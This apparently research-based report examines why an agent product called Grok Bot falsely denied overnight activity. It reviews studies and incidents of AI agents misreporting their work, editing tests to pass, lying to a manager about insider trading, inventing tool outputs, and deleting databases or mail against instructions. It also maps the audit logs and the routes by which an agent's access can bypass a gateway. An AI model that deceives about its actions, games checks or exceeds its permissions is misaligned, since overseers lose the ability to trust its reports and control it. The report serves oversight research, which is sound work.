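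Nobody asked these agents what they had done, which is an important difference from Grok Bot's case. Their remarks come from working notes that the researchers read afterward, without a formal test in mind. Nearly all the runs start from one session with one small model. The software also told every agent that a compaction had taken place. If Grok Bot had no such warning about its background turns, it was in a worse position than these agents were.

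Woolford designed a third method, which tells the agent what kinds of content have been removed, warns it that what remains is a set of earlier claims, and points it to a search tool. With this method, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. Removing the explanation reduced that to 20, a drop that could be due to chance. The explanation had a clearer effect on what the agents searched for. With it, 8 of their 37 searches were about the plan or earlier decisions, and without it, none of 37 were. An agent apparently needs to know something about what is missing before it will search for the right thing. This is a reason to tell Grok Bot's model that check-ins exist, even if the platform never shows it their contents.

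Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether a partial memory is better than an empty one. A model adds up a bill, say for seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. The correct total is $46, but Kwon plants a false subtotal for the pens, and the model answers $55. Kwon then carries a short note into a new session and tells the model where the mistake was, without giving the correct figure. If the note contains only the $55 total, the model has nothing to recalculate from.

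Four of the eight models still gave a confident wrong number, but declined to answer when the note was empty. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases. When Kwon made them reply through a form with no way to decline, they repeated the inherited wrong number in 72% to 100% of cases, but never when the note was empty.

Grok Bot answered even though its search came back empty. This may be because an empty activity record suggests that there was no activity, whereas an empty note about a bill doesn't suggest any particular total. The bot's history also contained refused offers, which could have acted like the $55, as a leftover conclusion that seems to settle the question.

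### Agents with the record in front of them

Agents with complete records also misreport what they did, so adding the overnight requests to Grok Bot's transcript might not end its false denials.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of their review. Every collection fitted in the models' context windows. The study counted a file as missed only if no line unique to it reached the agent. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or didn't disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

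Grok-4.6 shows how much depends on what one counts. It made an outright false claim of full coverage in 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 54. So it misled the reader in about 10% of those reviews or about 76%, depending on whether silence counts. (Grok Bot may have been running a different company's model, so neither figure is an estimate for it.)

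The researchers made the collections large and spread the important evidence across many files, partly because real codebases look like that and partly because simpler collections didn't reliably bring out the behaviour. They warn against generalising the rates to all agent tasks. When the researchers required agents to hand parts of the work to subagents, coverage improved, but the reviews that remained incomplete were no more honest, and those from the Claude models were less honest.

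These agents also claimed work they hadn't done, whereas Grok Bot denied work it had done. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a job, because a grader who sees only a convincing report can't tell whether the work was real. That would explain an inflated review, but it doesn't obviously explain why a bot would claim to have been idle, unless training has taught the model something broader, such as telling users what they would like to hear.

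*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) documents some false denials. The researchers gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. Loading the module ran the planted code, which only wrote a marker file, and a monitor outside the agent's environment logged every change. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the final report didn't mention the problem. In three of the other 13, the agent mentioned the planted file but denied that it had run, though the log showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

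Three denials are too few to give a rate, but they resemble the NewCore case in that an agent said something didn't happen and an outside log showed that it did. The records available to the agents were also similar in one respect. An agent had its own commands in its context, but an ordinary library call could load the planted file as a side effect without any notice, so some of the denials could be honest errors.

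The silence in most of the other reports is harder to explain by ignorance. Agents had expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials, so at least 33 of the 49 silent reports came from agents that had noticed something wrong.

Still, omitting an action differs from denying it, and every readable report omits a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports from 5,115 agent sessions with the session logs and found that the reports omitted about 91% of the logged actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and four claims about them, and a report that covered everything would have been as long as the log. An omission is misleading when the reader would want to know about the missing item. NewCore's employee had asked a direct question, so brevity was no excuse in that case.

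For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of runs, by editing the test or writing a special case to satisfy it. They clearly disclosed the conflict, which a user would plainly want to know about, in 27% of cases, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%.

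If Grok Bot had been concealing its requests, we would expect its context to look roughly like this, with the relevant fact in the reasoning but not in the reply. But the motive in these tests seems to have been weak. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, no cheating occurred in 280 further runs.

Before the test, the models also answered hypothetical dilemmas about whether they would take a shortcut at work. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut, but then cheated more than any other model in the registered test. Asking a bot whether it would read mail at night is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether it did, although the second question has problems too.

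### Direct questions about a past action

In the studies above, the researchers mostly read reports that the agents wrote at the end of a task. NewCore's employee instead questioned the bot afterwards. Scheurer and colleagues introduced the best-known experiment with that design in 2023. The agent plays a stock trader who manages a firm's portfolio and gets an inside tip about a merger. If it trades on the tip, it must explain the trade to its manager, who asks directly whether it knew about the merger in advance. It isn't told to use the tip or to lie.

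Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the scenario with seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of all runs, or about seven in eight of those with a trade, they gave a deceptive report and kept to it under questioning. Teams of three agents did so in 62.2% of all runs. In one published example, the model reasoned that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response", then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity.

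The conversation is very close to the one at NewCore, but the experiment is much weaker as evidence about Grok Bot. The agents had the tip and the trade in their context, they had broken a serious rule, and in some versions the firm's survival was at stake. The models are also well behind those that agent services now use. The experiment does show that a language model can give a false answer about its own conduct because the truth would be awkward, and that its reasoning may plainly show this to anyone who can read it.

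Current models look better in more ordinary work. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Amazon, Venmo and similar apps. Each task put the agent under some pressure, such as a usage limit, a corrupted file or a threat to replace it. The researchers then checked the agent's reports against what it had seen and done. None of Claude Opus 5's reports were judged deceptive, and few of GPT-6 Astra's were. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive reports. In one task it used up its quota of mailbox queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

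These are the same kinds of accounts that Grok Bot connects to, but the events in the experiment were recent and in the agent's context. Zhang and colleagues don't try to judge intent when they call a report deceptive. They count it as falsification if it makes an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts. Grok Bot's "inactive" would probably meet that definition even if the bot had searched honestly and found nothing. Their definition of concealment is stricter because the agent must already have observed the fact it leaves out.

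(The judge was another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the nine under test. It came out with one of the higher rates, so there is no sign that it favoured itself.)

A model can also fail to use a record that is in its context. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) uses a memory test from psychology. A model sees a pair of words, or sees one word and makes up the second, and must then say whether the second word came from the user or from itself. When asked straight away, six older open models were always right about their own words. When asked after a list of 10 or 20 pairs, they were right about their own words 48% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

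Without corrective feedback, the models did worse than that, at 38%, because they tended to credit their own words to the user. After the delay, a model's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right on a given item. Larger and newer models may well do better on such a short list, but an agent's transcript can run to thousands of lines. A transcript that mixes the user's actions with the agent's would need clear labels. This matters for Grok Bot because it acts under its owner's identity.

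### Reports of actions that never took place

A model can also report an action it never took. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model that claimed to have run code it had no means of running. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. This evidently didn't solve the wider problem, because the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

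Agents with real tools do something similar when the tools fail. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), some agents faced with broken tools and missing files invented the results they were supposed to fetch. In the worst cases, an agent wrote a synthetic report, then opened and analysed it as though it came from another source. Checking twice would not catch this, because both checks would find the agent's own invention.

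*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and claimed to see a message confirming the payment, although the tool output contained no such message. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details that it had never seen. In one shopping task in *AgentDecept*, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote what looked like tool outputs in its own reply, including return numbers, when the real calls had ended in errors.

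These cases make it plausible that Grok Bot invented its two checks. They don't show that it's likely, because most of these agents were under pressure to show that they had finished a job, while Grok Bot was only answering an employee's question about the previous night. An agent that makes up a payment confirmation reports an event that didn't occur. If Grok Bot made up its checks, it also used them to deny events that did occur.

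False reports of this sort are difficult to catch by reading them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed tasks in simulated personal apps, among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. In 75.8% of the failures, the agent said it had succeeded when the apps' database showed it hadn't. AI judges tended to miss these cases because they took the agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. A user who sees only the chat has little other evidence to check.

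This is also a reason to prefer experiments that measure conduct without a judge. Smyth and colleagues used an agent's tool calls to determine which files it had touched, and used a model only to classify what the agent claimed about them. The monitor in the planted-file experiment likewise recorded file changes regardless of what the agent said.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report accurately on themselves. After the model answers a user, the system asks it for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession on those points. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training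 for admitting a violation, and it receives more reward when the admission is accurate.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It printed the required number after each sentence, presumably to get past a grader that wouldn't count the words, but the sentences weren't those lengths. In its confession, the model admitted that the counts were wrong.

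OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI describes the result as a 4.4% chance, averaged over those tests, that the model breaks an instruction and fails to confess. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher than 4.4%, unless the model broke an instruction every time. If it broke one in half of its answers, for example, it failed to admit about 9% of the violations.

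Almost all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. Grok Bot's denial would be a miss of that sort if its context contained no record of the overnight requests. Training changes how a model uses the text in its context, but it can't supply a missing record. The requests went out from one customer's account after training had finished, so the model's weights contain no trace of them.

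The scoring has the same limitation. OpenAI rewards a confession for being complete and supported by evidence, without knowing for certain what the model did. This relies on the truth being easier to support than an invention. If the scoring model read a transcript with the background turns missing, "I was inactive overnight" would look complete and well supported, and training could reward the false denial.

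Confessions could help in two more modest ways. Rewarding a model for listing uncertainties might teach it to say that its records could be incomplete. Also, a confession concerns the answer the model has just given, so the platform could ask for one at the end of each background turn, while the requests are still in the context. It could then save the confession where the bot will find it in the morning, though the benefit would come from the saved text.

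Training can help more when a model has the facts but misstates them. Onyame and colleagues trained their trading agents on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, including examples of admitting earlier dishonesty. Sustained deception by teams fell from 62% of runs to 30%. They then used a small honesty-trained model to guide larger models' training on their own outputs. In one high-pressure condition where the instructions also stressed ethics, this lowered the rate from 80% to 3%.

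*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into add-on weights that stay switched off while the main model works. The honesty training therefore can't change how the model does its job, whereas training confessions into the main weights might. But the add-on can't recover events that the platform has removed either.

### Reporting an action and reporting a reason

A log somewhere records whether an agent opened a mailbox, but not why. To test the agent's explanation, researchers have to change something in the prompt, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and then check whether the model mentions that influence.

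Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is about explanations of this second type. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, but what they write can leave out what drove the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested for this by adding a cue to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models described how it had influenced them. Reasoning models described the cue's influence much more reliably than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes later work in which models appeared faithful but still left out key factors.

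These results don't show how often reports like Grok Bot's are wrong. A model could describe its tool calls accurately and still misstate its motives, or be honest about a cue in a question and still claim to have read a file it never opened.

Researchers disagree about how much access models have to information about their own workings. *Split Personality Training* cites experiments as showing that models have privileged access, meaning they can get information about themselves that an outside observer couldn't get from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence mixed and concludes that such access is limited at best.

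The disagreement has limited bearing on the overnight denial, because even perfect introspection would cover only the run of the model that was writing the answer, and the runs that sent the requests had ended hours before. If the employee had pasted the gateway log into the chat and asked the bot why it had sent the requests, it could have worked out a likely reason from the log and its instructions. But it would have had no memory of the decision, and would have been interpreting the evidence much as an outsider would.

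## Other deployed systems asked about their own conduct

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and kept a full log to check the answers against. When people question a product they use, the evidence is whatever survives, such as a screenshot or a backup. The well-documented cases besides NewCore's include two denials from the Grok chatbot, a partly false confession from a coding agent and a mostly accurate confession from an email agent.

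### Grok's two denials

In July 2025 the Grok chatbot, which answers people on the social network X, wrote graphic descriptions of raping Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher, after several users prompted it to. Stancil kept screenshots, and X deleted many of the obscene posts. Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that when CNN asked Grok to explain its statements, it answered, "I didn't threaten to rape Will Stancil or anyone else."

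This denial can also be read narrowly, since a violent fantasy written at a stranger's request is arguably not a threat, but Grok didn't draw that distinction. It then described "those responses" as part of a broader problem with "the AI", and called itself "a different iteration, designed to avoid those kinds of failures." Grok evidently had some information about the episode, perhaps from a search or from CNN's question, so a missing record doesn't explain the denial very well.

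The claim to be a different iteration may have been true in some sense, because Musk said that day that the company was addressing the problem. But the question was about the product, so the claim didn't answer it. This problem is more serious for Grok Bot, because one run of a model has to answer for what earlier runs did. If "I" means only the run that is answering, Grok Bot can truthfully say "I did nothing overnight" every morning without telling the user whether earlier runs did anything.

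On the same Wednesday, a post on the Grok account acknowledged "recent posts made by Grok" and promised to remove the inappropriate ones, according to The Independent. Presumably a person wrote that post. NewCore later got a similar pair of answers from Grok Bot and its support.

The second denial came a month later, after X suspended Grok's account on 11 August. The account's page showed "account suspended" for about 20 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*. When a user later asked whether the suspension had really happened, Grok said it hadn't and called the rumour "likely misinformation". In other replies, it acknowledged the suspension and blamed either inappropriate posts or its statements about Gaza.

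Al-Sibai reports in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* that Grok also denied the suspension when users showed it screenshots, which it called "fabricated". In another reply it argued that if its account were suspended, "I couldn't reply to you!" That shows only that the account was working when Grok replied, but the question was about an earlier time. If Grok Bot really searched, it made a similar mistake by treating what it could see in the morning as proof of what had happened overnight.

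With the screenshots, though, Grok had the record in its context and rejected it. Some doubt was reasonable, because people do post doctored screenshots and a model often can't tell whether an image is real. A careful answer would have explained that. Grok Bot might also reject a screenshot of a gateway log that a user pasted in.

X users had also unintentionally tested how stable Grok's answer was by asking it much the same question many times. Grok gave three incompatible explanations, which suggests that it invented at least some of them. Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to that reply, in effect telling the press to disregard Grok's explanation. The article's first sentence nevertheless says that Grok "admitted" to hate speech. A model can produce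 an admission or a denial without any information about what happened, but an admission seems more trustworthy because people rarely confess to things they didn't do.

### A confession that overstated the damage

Replit is a service whose AI agent builds software from a user's description. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, after he had told it not to change any code without permission. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts the episode from Lemkin's posts on X. The agent admitted the deletion, called it "a catastrophic error of judgement" and said it had violated Lemkin's explicit instructions.

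It also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. It said a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

The Replit agent's account contained a true statement, a false one and at least one that nobody can check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The rollback disproved the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. In the version that Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which cannot be checked against database logs. That reads like the explanation a human engineer might give after a disaster, and the model probably learned it from such explanations.

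The agent could have consulted better evidence about the rollback. The Stack quotes a description of the feature as covering "any database changes", but according to the next sentence a rollback affects the "development environment", and Lemkin's lost data was in production. A careful reader might have been unsure. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. Either way, the agent could have said it wasn't sure and suggested trying the rollback.

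xAI's *Frequently asked questions* gives Grok Bot's users advice that would have suited Lemkin, which is to have a bot check the current source for important decisions instead of relying on its memory. Replit's agent had something to check, which Grok Bot apparently lacked when NewCore's employee asked about the night.

The error also made the agent look worse. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could restore. An attempt at concealment would be unlikely to include invented damage, so a wrong guess is the better explanation for this falsehood. Lemkin also accused the agent of falsehoods that were more self-serving, including fake reports and lies about a software test. Those are closer to the inflated reports in the laboratory studies than to a denial.

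### An accurate account from an email agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. It began deleting mail in bulk. Yue sent several messages ordering it to stop, then ran to the computer and killed the processes.

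This incident is unusually well documented because the agent's commands appeared in the same chat as Yue's messages. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a command, labelled the "nuclear option" in a note, that would move almost everything older than 15 February to the trash. Yue's orders to stop appear between the commands, about a minute apart.

Afterwards, Yue told the agent that it seemed to have been deleting emails without approval. The agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The screenshot confirms the violation. The agent could probably see the same evidence, since it had sent the commands in that chat, though killing the processes may have cleared part of its context.

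The agent's claim "I remember" is more doubtful. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened context no longer contained the instruction to wait. If that's right, the agent was unlikely to remember the instruction in the ordinary sense. It could have found it again in the chat or a saved file, or inferred it from Yue's complaint about deletions "without my approval". Or Yue's explanation may be wrong, in which case the agent had the instruction all along and went ahead regardless. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a review of the public evidence, notes that there are no published session logs, full transcript or investigation by the developer. The admission is therefore good evidence that the agent broke the rule, but poor evidence of why it did so.

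Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent then said it had written the rule into its memory and that "It won't happen again". A user can check whether the agent saved the rule by opening the memory file. A guide to OpenClaw from Panaversity tells users to check because the agent may reply "Got it, noted!" without saving anything. The agent's promise that it won't happen again has about the same value as Grok Bot's promise to stop offering its user recurring work.

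Even the accurate part of this account was an easy test, because Yue already knew about the deletions and mentioned them in the question. An agent that simply agreed with its user would have got it right. Lemkin had also posted about a suspected deletion before sharing the Replit agent's confessions. NewCore's employee asked an open question, so the agent had no accusation to agree with. Distinguishing accuracy from agreement would require accusing an agent of something it hadn't done and seeing whether it confessed.

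### What other Grok Bot users found

VelvetShark's *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs* describes a more demanding kind of accurate report, in which a bot discloses a failure before anyone points it out. VelvetShark, a Grok Bot user, moved five days of real work to a team of eight bots and logged every job. When a keyword service broke during one job, the research bot reported that it was blocked and didn't invent any numbers. It finished the job after VelvetShark fixed the access key. This happened more than once.

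The same log contains a wrong or at least misleading record. A post on an Instagram page went live, although the routine responsible for it has the status "Interrupted before it finished". The status could be literally true if the routine published the post and then stopped before its last step. VelvetShark still can't tell which process published it, and all eight bots share the same computer and logins. A bot that found that status the next morning could easily tell its user, wrongly, that nothing had gone out.

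On another occasion, a bot that was supposed to read one tweet ran the write command instead and posted from VelvetShark's account, so Grok Bot does not always ask before it writes. VelvetShark noticed because a public post is hard to miss. Two Gmail accounts and two calendars were also connected, and if a background turn had searched them, the log of 67 jobs would probably look the same.

Some users have noticed unexplained activity from their bills. International Business Times UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026), published the day before NewCore went to support, describes subscribers whose weekly allowances ran out or fluctuated overnight. There is little evidence that the check-ins were responsible. Background work can only reduce an allowance, so the fluctuations suggest an accounting or display error in at least some cases. The amounts also look too large. VelvetShark's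 jobs, including the setup, used 29% of a week's allowance on Cursor's top individual plan, and at that rate the full allowance would cover roughly 230 jobs. A night of looking through calendars shouldn't use that much, though it could exhaust what was left of a smaller allowance. Musk blamed high costs without saying whether the problem was with the limits, the accounting or the display.

In an earlier thread on Cursor's forum, *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a customer reported losing $275 in credits while Grok Bot was working, with charges for models the customer had never chosen. Stopping the bot stopped the charges. The customer guessed that the bot was handing work to subagents, but the app gave users no way to see them.

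A Cursor employee told a customer that the bot had drawn on the customer's credits only after the weekly allowance ran out, as designed. The customer replied that the credits had been falling well before then, and the employee conceded the mistake. The employee had declined to give another customer in the same thread a verdict without seeing the account's exact numbers. People also fill gaps in a record with general knowledge of how a product works, as the employee did when explaining the credits.

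Nobody in the thread reports asking the bot itself, so it isn't a second case of false denial. *Grok code looping forever*, a complaint from about March 2026 on the same forum, is closer to one, though the error is reversed. The user had told Grok Code, a coding model, to delete some code. It deleted nothing but reported success, an error it could have discovered by opening the file. Cursor's staff replied that the complaint matched problems they had been seeing, which suggests that this wasn't an isolated failure.

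### Why incidents can't give a rate

These cases show that products in ordinary use give false accounts of themselves even when no researcher has set up a situation to provoke them. They also add to the kinds of error to look for. A system can deny something it did, claim something it didn't do, give several reasons for one event, or accurately admit what it did but misstate the consequences.

These cases provide very little evidence of how often this happens, because an agent that correctly reports routine work, such as reading three emails, doesn't make the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the OpenClaw case in its incident monitor because the system malfunctioned and deleted mail without consent (*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026). The agent's largely accurate account became public only because of that damage. Likewise,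 Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (2026) reports an exposure of private finances, which would have been news whatever the bot said about it later.

These cases are also more likely to become public when someone well known is involved. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, Lemkin has a large audience of founders, and Grok belongs to Elon Musk. An accountant whose agent misreported the same facts might have complained only to a colleague.

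There are fewer independent observations of the Replit incident than articles about it. The Replit entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, reprints The Register's article, which relies largely on Lemkin's posts. Fortune and Tom's Hardware draw on the same posts. Masad's confirmation of the deletion adds evidence beyond those posts. Retellings can also distort details. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports a denial in its headline, but the article quotes the agent admitting what it did.

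All of this makes false accounts look more common than they are. But false denials that users believe are never reported as incidents, which makes false accounts look less common. Lemkin could try the rollback, X's users had seen the suspended page, and NewCore's employee had a gateway log. The published cases are therefore those in which somebody could see the evidence, and reading a mailbox leaves much less visible evidence than deleting a database.

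Nobody knows which bias is larger. Suppose users ask their agents 100,000 questions about what the agents have done. Ten false answers would come to light if 1% were false and users caught one in 100 of those, or if 10% were false and users caught one in 1,000. VelvetShark's log is better than a news search in one respect, since it includes the jobs that went well. But it records whether the bots finished their work, not whether what they said about it was true.

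## Which records can show what an agent did

A Grok Bot user who doubts what a bot says it did overnight can check its claims against up to five records, but most users can open only one or two of them.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it captures | What it misses | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer | Nobody, until it appears in the chat | Whatever the model finds in its context | Anything the model can't look up | The user |
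| Chat history | Cursor | Messages, routines and tool activity in ordinary turns | Background check-ins | The user |
| Audit log | Cursor | Changes to settings, connections and routines | What the bots do in the accounts | Enterprise administrators |
| Action Recording | Cursor, for 90 days | Tool calls, commands and web pages opened | What a request asked for and what came back, unless the company exports that too | Enterprise administrators, through an export |
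| Gateway log | The company or its gateway vendor | Every request that reaches the gateway, including expired ones | Traffic that takes another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The app's own log | Google, Slack or GitHub | Some of the requests that reach the app | Requests that stop earlier, and often whether a person or a bot acted | The app's administrators |

People first ask the agent what it did, but its answer isn't independent of the other records, because the model writes it from whichever of those records it can search.

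### The audit controls of September 2026

xAI opened Grok Bot to large companies on 3 September 2026 with what SpaceXAI called "access, network, and audit controls". The control with the most promising name, the audit log, is little help with a question about the night. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, this log of administrative events leaves out the bots' actions, their prompts and their output. It could show that an employee had connected Gmail in October and had never created a routine, but not that a bot searched the mailbox on a particular night.

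Action Recording might show what an agent did during a check-in. Its documentation doesn't list check-ins among the things it captures, so whether it records them has to be inferred from the list of fields in Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference*. (OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending logs to a company's own monitoring software.) Cursor's servers make the calls to remote connected apps, and Cursor describes its entries for those calls as "observed by Cursor; cannot be skipped". That description doesn't depend on who started the turn, so a check-in that searches Gmail at 3 a.m. should produce an entry with the tool's name, how long the call took and whether it succeeded.

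An administrator would have trouble recognising the entry as a check-in, though. Cursor has a field for what started a turn, which can be a user, another bot, a routine or a subagent. The field is empty when the system started the turn, but it's also empty on every entry that Cursor's servers observe, including the call to Gmail.

The administrator would have to find other entries from the same turn that came from the bot's computer. If one of those has a user or a routine in the field, that user or routine started the turn. If the field is empty there too, the platform probably started it, although an older version of Grok Bot would also leave the field empty.

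Action Recording probably captures the requests that background turns send, without labelling them as background activity. A company with a gateway could test this by comparing the gateway's log with the Action Recording log for a night when no one messaged the bot.

Anthropic's logs for Cowork, its agent for office work, handle this somewhat better. *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an identifier shared by every event that a single user prompt triggered, so an administrator can start from a prompt and see everything the agent did in response.

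A company can also have Action Recording switched on and still have nothing to read, because the entries don't appear on the audit log page. Cursor calls the OpenTelemetry export "the customer path" to them, but the export doesn't send anything from before the company set it up. A company that sets it up on Tuesday can't use it to check what an agent did on Monday night.

Even a complete set of entries wouldn't show what the bot read by default. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export* gives the example of a bot that updates a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. A reviewer can see that the update happened but not which ticket changed. For mail, the reviewer could see that a search succeeded but not the search words or the results. A company can choose to export those as well, but Cursor cuts each of them off at 8 KiB, roughly 8,000 characters of plain English, so a long list of emails wouldn't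 fit.

Enterprise customers have since gained another possible source of records, inference hooks, which are still in beta. Before each request reaches the model, Cursor sends it to a security server that the company chooses, which can refuse it. SpaceXAI offers hooks for enforcing company policy, not for logging, but the requests include material the bot has gathered from apps. A company that saved them would therefore have the best available evidence of whether an email reached the model.

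### What customers on other plans can see

Customers on the self-serve Teams plan get none of these records. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a changelog of software documentation, Cursor clarified on 3 September, the day of the enterprise launch, that Action Recording is only for Enterprise customers.

xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, last updated on 12 November, includes the question of whether an administrator can see what bots did for a team. The only part of the answer that applies outside the Enterprise plan is a usage page, which breaks spending down by product. A jump in usage overnight might suggest that a bot was busy, but it couldn't show whether the bot was reading mail or building a spreadsheet.

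Individual subscribers have even fewer records. Cursor's Action Recording covers only the bots of people who belong to a team, so support staff have no such entries to look up for anyone else. Cursor may well have other server logs, but it doesn't offer them to customers.

That leaves these customers with the chat history, whatever the connected app shows them, and a gateway if they set one up themselves. A user could also look at the mailbox, but unread messages prove very little, because fetching an email through a connector normally leaves it marked unread. Opening an email in a browser normally marks it as read, so a message that turned from unread to read overnight is a weak sign that something opened it in a browser or a mail program, possibly on the user's own phone.

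### Ways around a gateway

NewCore's log was informative because both employees had connected their accounts through the gateway. A bot can often reach the same mailbox in other ways, and the gateway does not record that access.

The user might also have added Gmail from Grok Bot's own list of apps, in which case the requests go straight from Cursor's servers to Google. Or the user might have signed in to Gmail in the browser on the bot's cloud computer, which lets the bot open the mailbox as a web page. SpaceXAI warns administrators that blocking an app doesn't block its website. All of a user's bots share that browser, so a sign-in for one job in September may still work for a different bot in December. If the user allows it, a bot can also run commands and read files on the user's laptop, which may hold a copy of the mail.

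A company's office network won't catch these requests either, because they travel between Cursor's cloud and Google without passing through the office.

Action Recording covers some of the browser activity. It keeps the address and title of each page, but Cursor strips the end of the address, where Gmail puts the identifier of an open message. The log could show that the bot opened Gmail, and the page title might include the subject line of an email.

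These browser entries are probably less reliable than the entries for connected apps. Cursor describes anything the bot's computer reports about itself as "best-effort", and by default a bot can run commands on that computer as root, with full control over the machine. An entry could go missing because of tampering or an ordinary crash.

A company on the Enterprise plan can block most of these routes by restricting the bots' computers to a list of approved destinations that includes the gateway but not Google's mail servers. It must also turn on "Apply to MCP servers", because the list doesn't otherwise cover connectors that run from Cursor's servers. An empty gateway log is then much stronger evidence that the bot didn't use the mail account, just as finding nothing in a good record lowered the odds in the earlier probability example. Administrators on the Teams plan can't set such a list,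 so their best substitute is to connect mail only through the gateway and never sign in to the mail account in the bot's browser.

### Why the app's log may name the wrong actor

Google's log of access to a Gmail account can only include requests that reach Google. NewCore's 31 requests expired at the gateway before it forwarded them, so they would not appear in the logs at Google, Slack or GitHub.

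Apps also differ in how much they log reading, which is far more frequent than writing and usually changes nothing. Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google's office programs, lets administrators see which outside programs hold tokens, and on some editions it also logs calls those programs make. Slack's audit log is for its largest customers and has mostly covered sign-ins, settings and files, so a bot that reads messages in a channel may leave no record there. GitHub's logging of reads depends on how the reader accessed the code and on the company's settings.

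When a read does appear, it is usually listed under the employee's name, because the bot used the employee's credentials. To tell the two apart, an administrator needs to know which program made the request. GitHub's *Monitoring activity in your enterprise* lists guides to finding events by access token and to displaying the IP addresses that requests came from. An administrator could use the token to separate requests made through the connection to Cursor from the employee's own work in a browser, but not to identify which bot sent a request, because all of the employee's bots share that connection. If a gateway holds the credentials, the app's log will identify the gateway, and an administrator will need the gateway's own log to trace the request to the agent.

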